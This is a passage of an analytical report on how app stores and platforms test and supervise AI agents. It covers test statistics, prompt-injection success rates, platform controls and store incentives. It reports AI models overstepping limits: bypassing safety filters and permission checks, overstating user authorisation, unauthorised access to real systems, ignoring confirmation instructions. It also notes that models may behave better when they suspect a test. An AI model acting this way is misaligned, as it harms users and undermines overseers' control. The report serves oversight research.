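Suppose the travel agent fails to ask before paying in 1% of runs, and a model upgrade raises this to 5%. If the store runs five payment tests, it has about a 23% chance of seeing at least one failure after the upgrade, and a 5% chance before it. Five tests therefore give little evidence of whether the agent has become worse, especially if all five succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the store would need nearly 300 runs of each version. Software can do this for popular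 agents, but someone has to pay for the model usage, and the tests must not buy real tickets.

The most practical approach is probably to review changes according to what they let an agent do. A new tool, a wider search or permission to spend money would need review before release, while a fix that adds no new abilities would go out at once and be retested afterwards. OpenAI already does part of this, but it would still have to trust developers about fixes to code it can't see, unless it required them to hand over the code for the riskiest tools.

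Stores could also show on the listing the date of the last test, the model used in it and the date of the last known change. This would take very little effort. A traveller could then see that the store last tested the agent in June, with a model that the developer has since replaced.

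## What review can learn about an honestly made agent

Even if the travel agent's developer hides nothing and changes nothing after approval, the agent can still harm its users. It may make an ordinary mistake, such as misreading the conference programme and buying a ticket for the wrong day. It may forward invoices to a stranger because a third party put that instruction in an email, which is prompt injection. Or the model itself may behave in an unwanted way, for instance by bypassing a payment limit to complete a booking.

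### What a clean test proves

Mistakes are the easiest of these to reason about because they occur more or less at random. If an agent fails a fraction p of its tasks, and a reviewer tries n tasks picked independently from those that users will give it, then each task succeeds with probability 1 − p and all n succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The reviewer therefore sees at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

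| Share of tasks that fail | Chance that 8 tests reveal a failure | 50 tests | 3,000 tests | Failures in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 39% | Over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 5% | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 26% | 100 |

If the travel agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, 50 tests have only about a 5% chance of revealing a failure. But 100,000 users who each give the agent ten tasks a day would see about 1,000 failures daily.

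The formula also gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean result. An agent that passes all eight test cases, the number OpenAI asks for, could still fail up to 31% of the time at 95% confidence. The true rate could be even higher, because the developer wrote the cases and they are hardly a random sample. Only three of the eight test whether the agent declines a request, and an agent that passes all three could still wrongly comply up to 63% of the time at the same confidence level.

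With more tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, provided none fail. Ruling out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 hours of a reviewer's time at two minutes per trial.

Software could run the trials faster, but a rule that allows no failures would also reject good agents. An agent that fails on average once in 3,000 tasks is well inside the limit, yet it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If the store allowed one failure, it would need about 4,700 trials to reach the same confidence.

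### Faults that appear every time

Short tests work much better on faults that are built into the product. If the developer never told the agent to ask before paying, the first test purchase will probably show it. An agent that requests a user's whole contact list to book a train will request the reviewer's too, and a broken login will also fail for the reviewer.

OpenAI advises developers whose plugins return undisclosed data to run a few realistic requests and list every user-related field that comes back, including debugging data. It then advises them to remove passwords, access tokens and internal identifiers that the task doesn't need. A handful of requests is enough to catch a mail search that attaches a login token to every result, because the token will appear in the first test.

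Some built-in faults appear only under certain conditions. OpenAI requires the destructive label even if a tool does something irreversible in only one mode or through a default setting. Suppose the travel agent can cancel ordinary tickets but not sale fares. A reviewer who books and cancels an ordinary ticket would see no reason for the label.

### The same task, several times

*CoworkerBench* (2026) measured how well agents handle everyday work in an organisation, where much of the difficulty is knowing what isn't theirs to decide, promise or share. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its maximum setting, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs each, it solved 84.0% in at least one run but only 50.0% in all three.

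On the remaining 32 tasks, the result varied between runs. In half of them, the agent did something the task prohibited during a failing run. For example, the agent completed a workday successfully in one run but made an advertiser an unapproved offer in others. A reviewer who saw only the successful run would have had no reason to object.

If the agent's chance of success had been 68.2% on every task, it would have solved about 32% of them three times in a row. It solved 50.0%, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. A reviewer therefore learns little from repeating an easy task, and a developer who picks the test cases will naturally pick tasks that the agent does well.

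These failure rates are also far above 1 in 1,000. An agent with a 68.2% success rate would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one of eight randomly chosen tasks. Even a short test would therefore show that the best agents are unreliable at demanding work, provided somebody other than the developer chose the tasks. The store would then have to decide how much failure to accept. OpenAI requires the submitted cases to pass but gives no acceptable failure rate for anything else.

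*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found an even wider gap over ten runs. Agent S3, which operates a computer using the older GPT-5 model, solved about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to randomness during a run, variation in the agent's behaviour and ambiguity in the request.

Store tests tend to remove ambiguity. OpenAI tells rejected developers to make their test cases "clear and unambiguous" if necessary. This is fair to developers, since a vague case has no right answer, but users don't write their requests that way. "Get me there the evening before" could mean the evening before the conference or the evening before the user's own talk.

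Two successful runs may also reach the same result differently. The travel agent might buy the right ticket in both runs but ask permission in only one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time, as well as whether it succeeds, and notes that varying steps make it harder to audit compliance with rules.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests a way to turn such measurements into a decision. Testers would set minimum results before the runs, report each measure separately instead of combining them into one score, and add runs where results vary or mistakes do more harm. A store that set its minimums in advance would find it harder to relax them for a popular developer. Separate measures would stop a high success rate from hiding a few unauthorised payments.

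### When an attacker picks the case

This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. That assumption fails for prompt injection, because an attacker picks the failing case. Suppose one in 1,000 hostile wordings works on the travel agent. Fifty tests would probably miss it, and honest emails would almost never contain it, but an attacker can keep trying wordings until one works and then send it to everyone.

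Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model warns that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. An attack that succeeds 0.1% of the time would still work about 100 times if it reached all 100,000 of the travel agent's users and each attempt were independent.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attack attempts. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and the attack also met criteria for concealment. The attackers could see the full conversation, which would rarely be possible in practice.

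Gray Swan, a security company that organises such contests, keeps attacks that work on many models and tries them on newer ones. It used 1,804 of these attacks for the results Anthropic published. Anthropic also reports tests against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on the same coding scenarios used in the tests. Other tests it reports were of the model inside Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's own products.

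Two other benchmarks come from outside the model makers' reports. *INFUSE* (2026) ran attacks on several companies' models with no added defences, and *LivePI* (2026) compared the routes hostile text takes to reach an agent.

| Test | Target | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 13 models | Contest entries | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
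| Anthropic, known attacks | Fable 5.1 without injection filters | 1,804 attacks that worked on many models | 0.1% on one attempt; 1.0% within 15 |
| Anthropic, coding | Fable 5.1 | The stronger version of Shade, 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% without injection filters; 12.80% with them |
| Anthropic, browser | Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork | Attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% without safeguards; 0% with the strongest set |
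| *INFUSE* | Models from several companies | Attacks on 40 tasks | 19.6% on average |
| *LivePI*, email only | Several models | Instructions hidden in messages | 2.0% to 20.0%, depending on the model |

The rates differ so much mainly because the attackers, models and safeguards differ, so the rows don't rank the models. Fable 5.1 resisted almost all the known attacks but failed against most attacks from an attacker trained on the test itself. Anthropic considers that attacker much better placed than a real one, who usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with each attempt. But anyone can install a publicly listed agent and study their own copy, so an attacker would know more about the travel agent than about a company's private system.

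Known attacks also lose their value as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too close to perfect for the results to reveal much. OpenAI responded by training a model to find new attacks. A store that reused one list of hostile emails for years would likewise learn little from it.

The browser test comes closest to measuring a finished product. With all safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded, which would ordinarily put the success rate below about 0.3%. But that limit applies only to attacks of the same kind, and these were first developed against Claude Opus 4.7.

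An agent's access also affects how well it resists attacks. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Models have improved quickly since then. In a similar test in September, attackers had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and breached Fable 5.1 in only two.

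But a store can't safely assume that an agent resists injection just because its model is new. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%. In its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, PromptArmor, a security vendor with an interest in finding weaknesses, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

### Conduct that few tests would catch

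Unwanted conduct by the model itself may be rarer still. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions in some fields. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Sometimes it overstated what the user had authorised. Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

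The travel agent, for example, might tell the payment tool that the user had approved a fare when the user had only asked about it. An agent can need dozens of completions for one task, so the rate per task could be higher than the rate per completion. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks, 3,000 tests would have about a 26% chance of revealing a case, while a million tasks a day would produce about 100 cases a day.

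Even specialists can overlook serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes how a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of its hacking ability. Anthropic found the incidents when a similar disclosure from OpenAI prompted it to review old transcripts. A travel agent is unlikely to face those circumstances, but a store's reviewers would have much less time to read transcripts.

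A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic screens its models' training for cases where a model notes that it is being graded, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good conduct in review is weaker evidence of good conduct in use, and more tests of the same kind don't fix that.

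### Relying on the model maker's tests

A store can rely on others for some of this work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios and further pre-release testing by outside evaluators, including the research group METR. Anthropic reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or overstep the limits it is given. No store could repeat such testing for every app, so it would make sense to ask developers which model they use and consult its published results.

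The store would have to read more than the headline results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test listed, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Whether it is the safer choice depends on which risk the store is worried about.

The larger problem is that these evaluations mostly leave out the finished agent. When Anthropic assessed the conduct of Mythos 5.1, it mainly tested the model itself, with various instructions and supporting software, and focused less on specific products, including its own. It could not have tested the travel agent's particular combination of instructions, tools and access to a real inbox.

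An agent's behaviour depends on the developer's instructions and how the agent handles messages, as well as on the model. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its own chat product improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a developer who writes different instructions may get different behaviour. In *LivePI*, instructions planted in a group chat succeeded against every model tested, so switching models would not have solved the problem. The researchers attribute this at least partly to how the agent handled chat messages.

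Safeguards can make the finished agent safer than the published figures suggest, as in the browser test, but an agent built by another company may not have them. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that most of the injection tests of Claude Haiku 5.5 excluded the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production. Anthropic also found weaknesses in sensitive conversations, such as those about self-harm, and so advises developers who build on the model to add their own safeguards. A store would need to know whether the developer had added them.

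A developer could truthfully tell the store that an agent runs on Fable 5.1 even though an older, more vulnerable model answers many of its requests. Anthropic's filters sometimes pass a request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, which answers in its place. In the harder coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

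Results for finished agents exist, but someone has to run the tests. *CoworkerBench* also tested Devin, a commercial software agent, with its maker's supporting software. Running on Opus 5.5 at high effort, Devin solved 35.0% of the tasks on a single run. A store could ask the travel agent's developer for a similar result, on tasks the developer did not choose, and check it with a few runs of its own.

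## What platforms can enforce while an agent runs

Apple and Google own the operating systems that the travel agent's app runs on, and OpenAI owns the assistant that calls a plugin's tools. Each company can therefore block an action when an agent attempts it, even if no reviewer foresaw it, but only if the action passes through something the company controls.

### Inside and outside the sandbox

On a phone, the first limit is the sandbox, which stops an app from accessing other apps' data and functions. The travel agent's app can save its own files but can't open the railway app's. The sandbox restricts every app, so it works even when nobody has recognised an app as malicious.

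Users can grant permissions as exceptions to the sandbox, and these permissions are getting narrower. Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* (2026) reports that Android users will be able to share their location with an app only while they are using it. The operating system can also record how apps use their permissions. Apple's App Privacy Report, which iPhone owners can switch on, lists the data and sensors each app used in the past seven days and the internet domains it contacted.

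The travel agent does most of its work on the developer's server. When the user connects their mail account, the server receives a token that lets it read the mail without the password. It can then search the inbox and compare fares while the phone is switched off. Apple's report would show that the app had contacted the developer's domain, but not how many emails the server read or where it sent them.

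### The dispute over UltraMob

Heer and Tsai disagree about how much the sandbox protects people when review fails, as it did with the UltraMob spyware. In comments that Tsai quotes, Heer credits iOS's architecture with impeding the spyware, "assuming users had denied each access prompt". He gives the App Store no credit and thinks it may have made people trust the app more. Tsai replies that the architecture failed too, because the app could read data outside its sandbox.

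Each is right about different data. A user who refused every permission request kept the microphone, location, contacts and photos private. Refusing did not protect WhatsApp data on phones that lacked the fix for the flaw the spyware exploited, because the flaw let the spyware bypass the sandbox.

Heer's condition matters more than the exploit because, as Tsai notes, the operation mostly tricked people into granting access. Someone who believes Apple has vetted an app has more reason to tap "Allow". The store's reputation may therefore have weakened the protection iOS offered, though nobody knows how many users refused.

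Users can hardly refuse an agent access to data it needs for its task. An AI travel agent can't find the dates of a conference without reading the user's email, whereas a signal-testing app works without access to photos.

### Named actions or free control of the screen

A platform can let an agent act inside other companies' apps in two ways. It can let the agent look at the screen and tap, as a person would. Or it can have each app publish a list of actions, such as "find trains" and "reserve a seat", and let the agent call only those.

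When an agent uses a published list of actions, it fills in fields such as the date and the train, and the operating system receives the action's name and these values before the action runs. The operating system could ask the user to confirm every reservation, or switch reservations off. When the agent controls the screen instead, the operating system detects a tap and has to work out what the button does. The agent can also reach anything in the app that the user can, including a button that deletes the account.

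A narrow interface limits an agent to a list of permitted actions. It doesn't stop the agent from making a valid reservation for the wrong day, and a dishonest developer can still give a harmless name to a function that does something else.

Apple describes its version, App Intents, as a way for developers to express an app's actions and data in a structured form. Since 3 November 2026, test versions of iOS 27.3 have let any developer offer custom actions to Siri. Apple's announcement gives booking a reservation and placing an order as examples (quoted in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, Tsai, 2026). *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that, for now, developers can only test these integrations internally.

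Apple engineers explained the limits at a question session two days later. According to Gubarenko's notes, *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26* (2026), an app can offer Siri at most 40 such actions, and its developer must opt in each existing one. Siri can make up to 32 calls within a skill. It can use a custom action only in certain contexts, such as when the user names the app or has it on screen. The engineers presented this last restriction as a way to reduce ambiguity, but it should also make it harder for a hostile email to trigger an action in an unrelated app.

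Developers can also supply skills, which Siri reads while it carries out a complex request. The engineers stressed that a skill guides the model but does not guarantee the order of steps or stop Siri from calling a tool directly. Siri might book a fare without checking whether it is refundable, even if the railway's skill lists that check first. The engineers advised building any sequence that must always happen into a single tool. The booking function would then do the check itself, and the model couldn't skip it.

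Siri processes these requests on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI tasks, which Apple designed so that even its staff can't read what users send. This protects people's mail and travel plans, but it also means Apple can't search old requests to find out what a suspicious app got Siri to do.

Android's equivalent is AppFunctions. Developers declare each function in a file before any agent can call it, and the functions run on the phone. Only "trusted, system-privileged" agents can call them, according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*. AOSP Books, a guide to Android's code, describes a further check against a list of permitted agents. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* states that, as of May 2026, only selected testers could use AppFunctions with Gemini, Google's assistant. An ordinary travel agent from Google Play could offer functions for Gemini to call, but probably couldn't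 call the railway's functions itself.

The Android version code-named Cinnamon Bun no longer identifies the calling agent to apps. Google wants functions to behave the same for every caller, and an app that can't identify an agent can't treat it worse than others. But the railway's app also can't refuse a particular agent that keeps making reckless bookings, so Android has to do that.

Many apps don't yet offer functions that an agent can call, so Google is also building a way for Gemini to control apps through the screen. McCullough (2026) announced a preview in *The Intelligent OS* for Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, limited to selected food delivery, grocery and ride apps in the US and Korea. Users can watch Gemini work and take over at any point. According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini can enter only the apps its user allows, and while it is active, the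 phone shows a notification that the user can't dismiss.

Google also plans a history of which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (August 2026) reports a still-empty "Agents" page in a test version of Android, apparently meant to include agents from companies other than Google. A 24-hour history would help someone who notices a strange booking the same evening, but not a traveller who discovers a duplicate ticket a week later.

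| Control | What the platform sees | What it can limit | What it records | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and permissions | Requests for data, sensors and connections | Each kind of access on the phone | Seven days of use on an iPhone, if switched on | Whatever a server does with the data or a mail token |
| App Intents | The action and its values | Number of actions, and when Siri can use them | Nothing on Apple's servers that its staff can read | What the app's own server does after the call |
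| AppFunctions | The function and its values | Which agents may call | Assistants and apps used in 24 hours (planned) | What the app's own server does after the call |
| Gemini's screen control | The screen and each tap | Which apps Gemini may enter | Live view; the same 24-hour history (planned) | Effects that never appear on the screen |
| ChatGPT's tool calls | Inputs and results | Which tools the model may call | The conversation | The developer's code, and any copies it makes |

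### Google's accessibility rule

Android's accessibility interface lets other companies' apps control the screen, but Google Play bans its use for autonomous action. Google also requires that any automation using the interface have "a narrow and clearly understood purpose". These are store rules, so Google enforces them by rejecting or removing apps.

Google has good reason to be strict, because the same access lets malware press buttons in a banking app. Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility* reports that a growing number of malware frameworks use this access, including Albiriox, which gives attackers remote control of a phone. In 2017, Google told developers to justify their use of the accessibility interface or risk having their apps removed from Play, but it backed down after developers protested.

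Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode on Android, goes further by removing accessibility access from any app not labeled as an accessibility tool, Privacy Guides reports. The phone itself enforces this restriction, so it doesn't depend on a reviewer spotting what an app does. However, password managers and automation tools that rely on the accessibility interface would lose some functions, because Google doesn't count them as accessibility tools.

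### What people approve

A platform can make an agent stop and ask the user before a consequential step. This is more reliable when the software around the model enforces the pause, because a model can ignore an instruction to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her email anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. If the software holds a payment until the user answers, for example, the model can't skip the confirmation.

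Google says that Gemini "is designed to require user confirmation" before purchases, which leaves open how firmly the system enforces this.

Even a prompt that always appears helps only if people read it. Yan asked 113 Americans who don't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the overreaching ones.

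A second group saw only the actions that a model flagged for review. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people approved 46.1% of them. A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

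Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the first group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. Without the phone call, the group's approval rate falls to 32%. No real money was at stake, and people might be more careful with their own bank accounts.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which a request looks harmless unless the reader knows what came before. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asking to send it. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the auditor is an approved recipient and the filename is ordinary.

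They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and 12 decisions each, half of them on actions that broke the user's limits.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
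| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The further gain from spelling out the effect is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two prompts could plausibly be zero. The test may also overstate how well all four designs work, because half of the requests were bad, and someone who sees one bad request in a thousand is likely to pay less attention.

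Careful decisions also take time that people may not want to give. In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At 33 seconds each, the same 18 decisions would take ten minutes a day.

Many people avoid the prompts by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In another 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The reports come only from people who had trouble, so they don't show how common it is to switch prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends partly on time, fatigue, trust and how risky the task feels.

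A platform would do better to prompt users only for a few serious actions and block clear violations automatically. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what an agent does and traces where each file's contents came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. But the monitor can only trace steps it observes, so if the travel agent assembles its file on the developer's server, Apple and Google cannot trace the file's contents.

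### Taking back an approval

Platforms can also check apps that people have already installed. Android's scanner, Google Play Protect, checks apps from any source, and Google can use it to disable or remove harmful ones. Apple's sandbox stops one app from inspecting another, so iPhone owners can't install an equivalent scanner. Neither arrangement helps much when an agent's harmful instructions are on a server, because the app on the phone contains nothing suspicious.

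A store can remove a malicious product once someone identifies it, but this often takes a long time. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that extensions containing malware had stayed in Google's browser extension store for 380 days on average. Half of the extensions with known but unintentional security flaws were still available and vulnerable two years after disclosure.

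More recent cases vary widely in duration. MySupport, the app that carried UltraMob, was on the App Store for about 188 days, though the versions that Osservatorio Nessuno analysed date only from the last 33 of those days. That compares with about eight days for the malicious version of postmark-mcp and around 18 months for the ShadyPanda extensions.

Outsiders found all three of these and most of the other well-known cases, but they may not find most malicious products. Apple removes far more apps for fraud each year than researchers write about, and it probably finds many of them through its own staff or users' complaints.

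Removing a listing stops new downloads but may not affect existing copies. Google can act on those through Play Protect, and Chrome can disable an extension that Google has identified as malware. Steve Jobs confirmed in 2008 that Apple could disable apps on people's iPhones, but an app that Apple only removes from the store normally keeps working. OpenAI has more control over its plugins, because ChatGPT makes every call to a plugin's tools and can stop making them. Skill hubs have the least control, because each user has a separate copy of the skill's folder.

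### After the agent is gone

Suppose Apple finds that the travel agent has been copying its users' mail, removes it from the store and disables it on every phone. The developer's server still holds a valid token for each mailbox and can keep reading new messages until the user or the mail company cancels the token. If the agent was watching for a cheaper fare, the server can also keep checking prices and buy the ticket, because that part of the agent never ran on the phone.

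The server also keeps the mail it has already copied. Apple can demand that the developer delete it, but can't check whether it has been deleted. Tickets remain booked, and an email sent to a stranger can't be taken back. Some bookings are refundable, but the user first has to find out about them, and may have deleted the only app that listed them.

A determined operator can also carry on elsewhere. According to dates published by Osservatorio Nessuno, a new website appeared on the same network nine days after Apple removed MySupport. It imitated the Italian lottery and pressed visitors to install the spyware for a chance to win gift cards.

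At this point the mail company may be able to do more than the store, because it issued the developer's tokens and can cancel them all at once. But it would first have to learn of the problem. When Apple removes an agent, it could tell the mail company what it knows, and tell everyone who installed the agent which accounts to disconnect and which recent bookings to check.

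## What platforms gain and lose by being strict

Nearly every check that would catch more bad agents costs money, and the company that would pay for it also earns money from the products it approves.

### A model of the choice

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a platform cares only about its own finances. R is the revenue it expects from a product, q is the chance that the product causes serious harm, and H is the size of that harm. The platform bears only a share of the harm, s, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. It therefore admits the product when

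R > q × s × H

A product with R = $3,000, q = 1%, H = $1 million and s = 5% has an expected harm of $10,000. The platform bears only $500 of that, so it admits the product and expects to gain $2,500. It would refuse only if its share of the harm rose above 30%.

Admitting the product isn't necessarily a mistake, since its users may get more than $10,000 of value from it. But the platform would still admit it if they got half as much.

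The gap also affects how much the platform spends on review. A perfect check would save it $500 on average and cost it $30 in revenue from the products it then refused, so it would pay at most $470 for one. Counting everyone affected, the same check could be worth nearly $10,000. The platform would therefore have no financial reason to run a $2,000 test, even though the test would be worth the money overall.

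A platform can also make the opposite error and reject a harmless product. Suppose the travel agent never fails and brings in $3,000, but its users stop making web searches that earned the platform $4,000. A platform that counts this loss will reject the agent. It can then call the rejection a safety decision, and outsiders will find it hard to tell that the motive was commercial.

These numbers are invented, and s is the hardest to estimate in practice. A newspaper story can raise it overnight. It is probably lowest when the people harmed are not the platform's customers.

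### Nudification apps

Nudification ("nudify") apps use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. They are a hard test of a store's incentives because they satisfy the paying customer while harming the person in the photo. Apple and Google both prohibit them.

The Tech Transparency Project, a research group run by the US watchdog Campaign for Accountability, investigated these apps three times in 2026. For *Broken Promises* (January), researchers searched both stores and used AI-generated photos of women to test the apps they found. *Dangerous by Design* (April) examined how people find the apps. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (October) described what happened when the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys.

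| Report | What the researchers tested | Apps that could undress people | Downloads | The apps' revenue | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Search results and a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 47 on Apple's store, 55 on Google's, 38 of them on both | 705 million | $117 million | 28 by Apple, 31 by Google |
| April | Top ten results for seven search terms | 18 of 46 on Apple's store, 20 of 49 on Google's | 483 million | $122 million | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |
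| October | First 15 results for 14 search terms, using teenagers' accounts | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | Some by each company |

The researchers chose search terms likely to turn up such apps, so the roughly 40% they found in April doesn't measure how common these apps are across the stores as a whole. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that the October total also includes apps that could only add bikini or lingerie images. The download and revenue figures cover all uses of each app, and many of these apps are general photo or video editors.

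Campaigners have sometimes confused the apps' revenue with the stores' share of it. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), for example, presents the apps' $3.9 billion in revenue as income for Apple and Google. The stores take up to 30% of in-app purchases, which would come to at most about $1.2 billion for the two companies together.

The April report is the most awkward for the stores because it found that they were helping people find the apps. Apple sells the ads in its App Store, and in three of the searches the top result was an ad for an app that could undress people. In one example from Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), a researcher typed "AI NS" and the App Store suggested "image to video ai nsfw", a search that returned several nudify apps in its top ten. On Google Play, a row of sponsored apps included one with a template called "AI remove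 clothes".

Some developers hide what their apps are for. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like innocent tools and revealed their real function after installation. Review can miss these for the same reasons it missed UltraMob. But the sponsored app on Google Play opened on a gallery of nude women. Unless its developer added the gallery after approval, anyone at Google who opened the app would have seen it.

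Revenue seems a doubtful explanation for the companies' weak response, at least for the apps in the January report, although Campaign for Accountability suggests it may be one. A full 30% of those apps' $117 million would be $35 million, split between two companies over the apps' whole lifetimes. Quintet cites an estimate by Mark Gurman of Bloomberg that the App Store brings Apple more than $20 billion a year. It seems more likely that not every image editor was checked properly because the checks would have cost money and skipping them had done the stores very little harm.

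Both companies removed apps after outsiders named them. By October they had also blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". This was a real improvement, but both still showed ads for nudify apps to the teenagers' accounts, and the removed apps kept working on the test phones. Apple announced stricter rules on intimate imagery and its new guideline against bait-and-switch apps three days after the researchers asked it for comment.

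A platform would behave this way if publicity raised its share of the harm. A company that hadn't known about the apps would also have removed them once it learned of them. But ignorance can excuse only the January findings, because after that both companies knew what kind of app to look for.

In November, three US senators wrote to Apple, Google and Meta, which had run advertisements for "nudify" apps. *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026) quotes them asking whether the stores can "identify repeat offenders" and "monitor apps after approval". A store would need to do both to supervise agents, and neither earns it revenue.

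### The threat Apple made in private

In January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photos of real women and children into sexualised images. Three senators urged Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok at once, according to a statement from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden. X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers and later promised to block such edits. Apple and Google kept both apps in their stores.

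Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok, which became public in April when NBC News obtained a letter from Apple to the senators. In the letter, quoted by MacTech (2026), Apple wrote that X had "substantially resolved its violations" in its next submission, but Grok "remained out of compliance". Apple rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple approved a later version.

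The private threat seems to have had some effect. Grok's own apps refused to undress women in uploaded photos when the Tech Transparency Project tested them for its April report. Removing Grok would also have punished many people who had never misused it. But Apple left the app on sale while the two companies negotiated, even though it had concluded that the app broke its rules. Anyone who looked at the listing during that time would have taken it for an ordinary approved app.

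The fix also covered only Grok's own app. In the same round of tests, an iPhone app called Uncensored AI – No Filter Chat told its user that xAI might process uploaded images, then produced a topless picture on request. Its developer in Tokyo said he had "no idea" that Grok could generate such extreme content, and tightened the settings. Many agents will also run on models from other companies, so a store that gets one developer to correct a fault may find the same fault in a dozen other products.

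Apple treated the chatbot app Talkie more harshly. In November 2026 it removed Talkie worldwide after reports that the app's AI characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Talkie had 11 million monthly users. The allegations against it were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that Apple is gentler with powerful developers.

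Apple did have more to lose by removing Grok. In August 2025, xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging among other things that Apple's store rankings favoured ChatGPT, which Apple had built into Siri. If Apple had removed Grok after that, xAI could have cited the removal as further evidence. Nobody outside Apple knows whether this influenced the decision, but a platform that competes with the developers it polices can get into legal trouble for being strict as well as for being lax.

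### When an agent competes with the store

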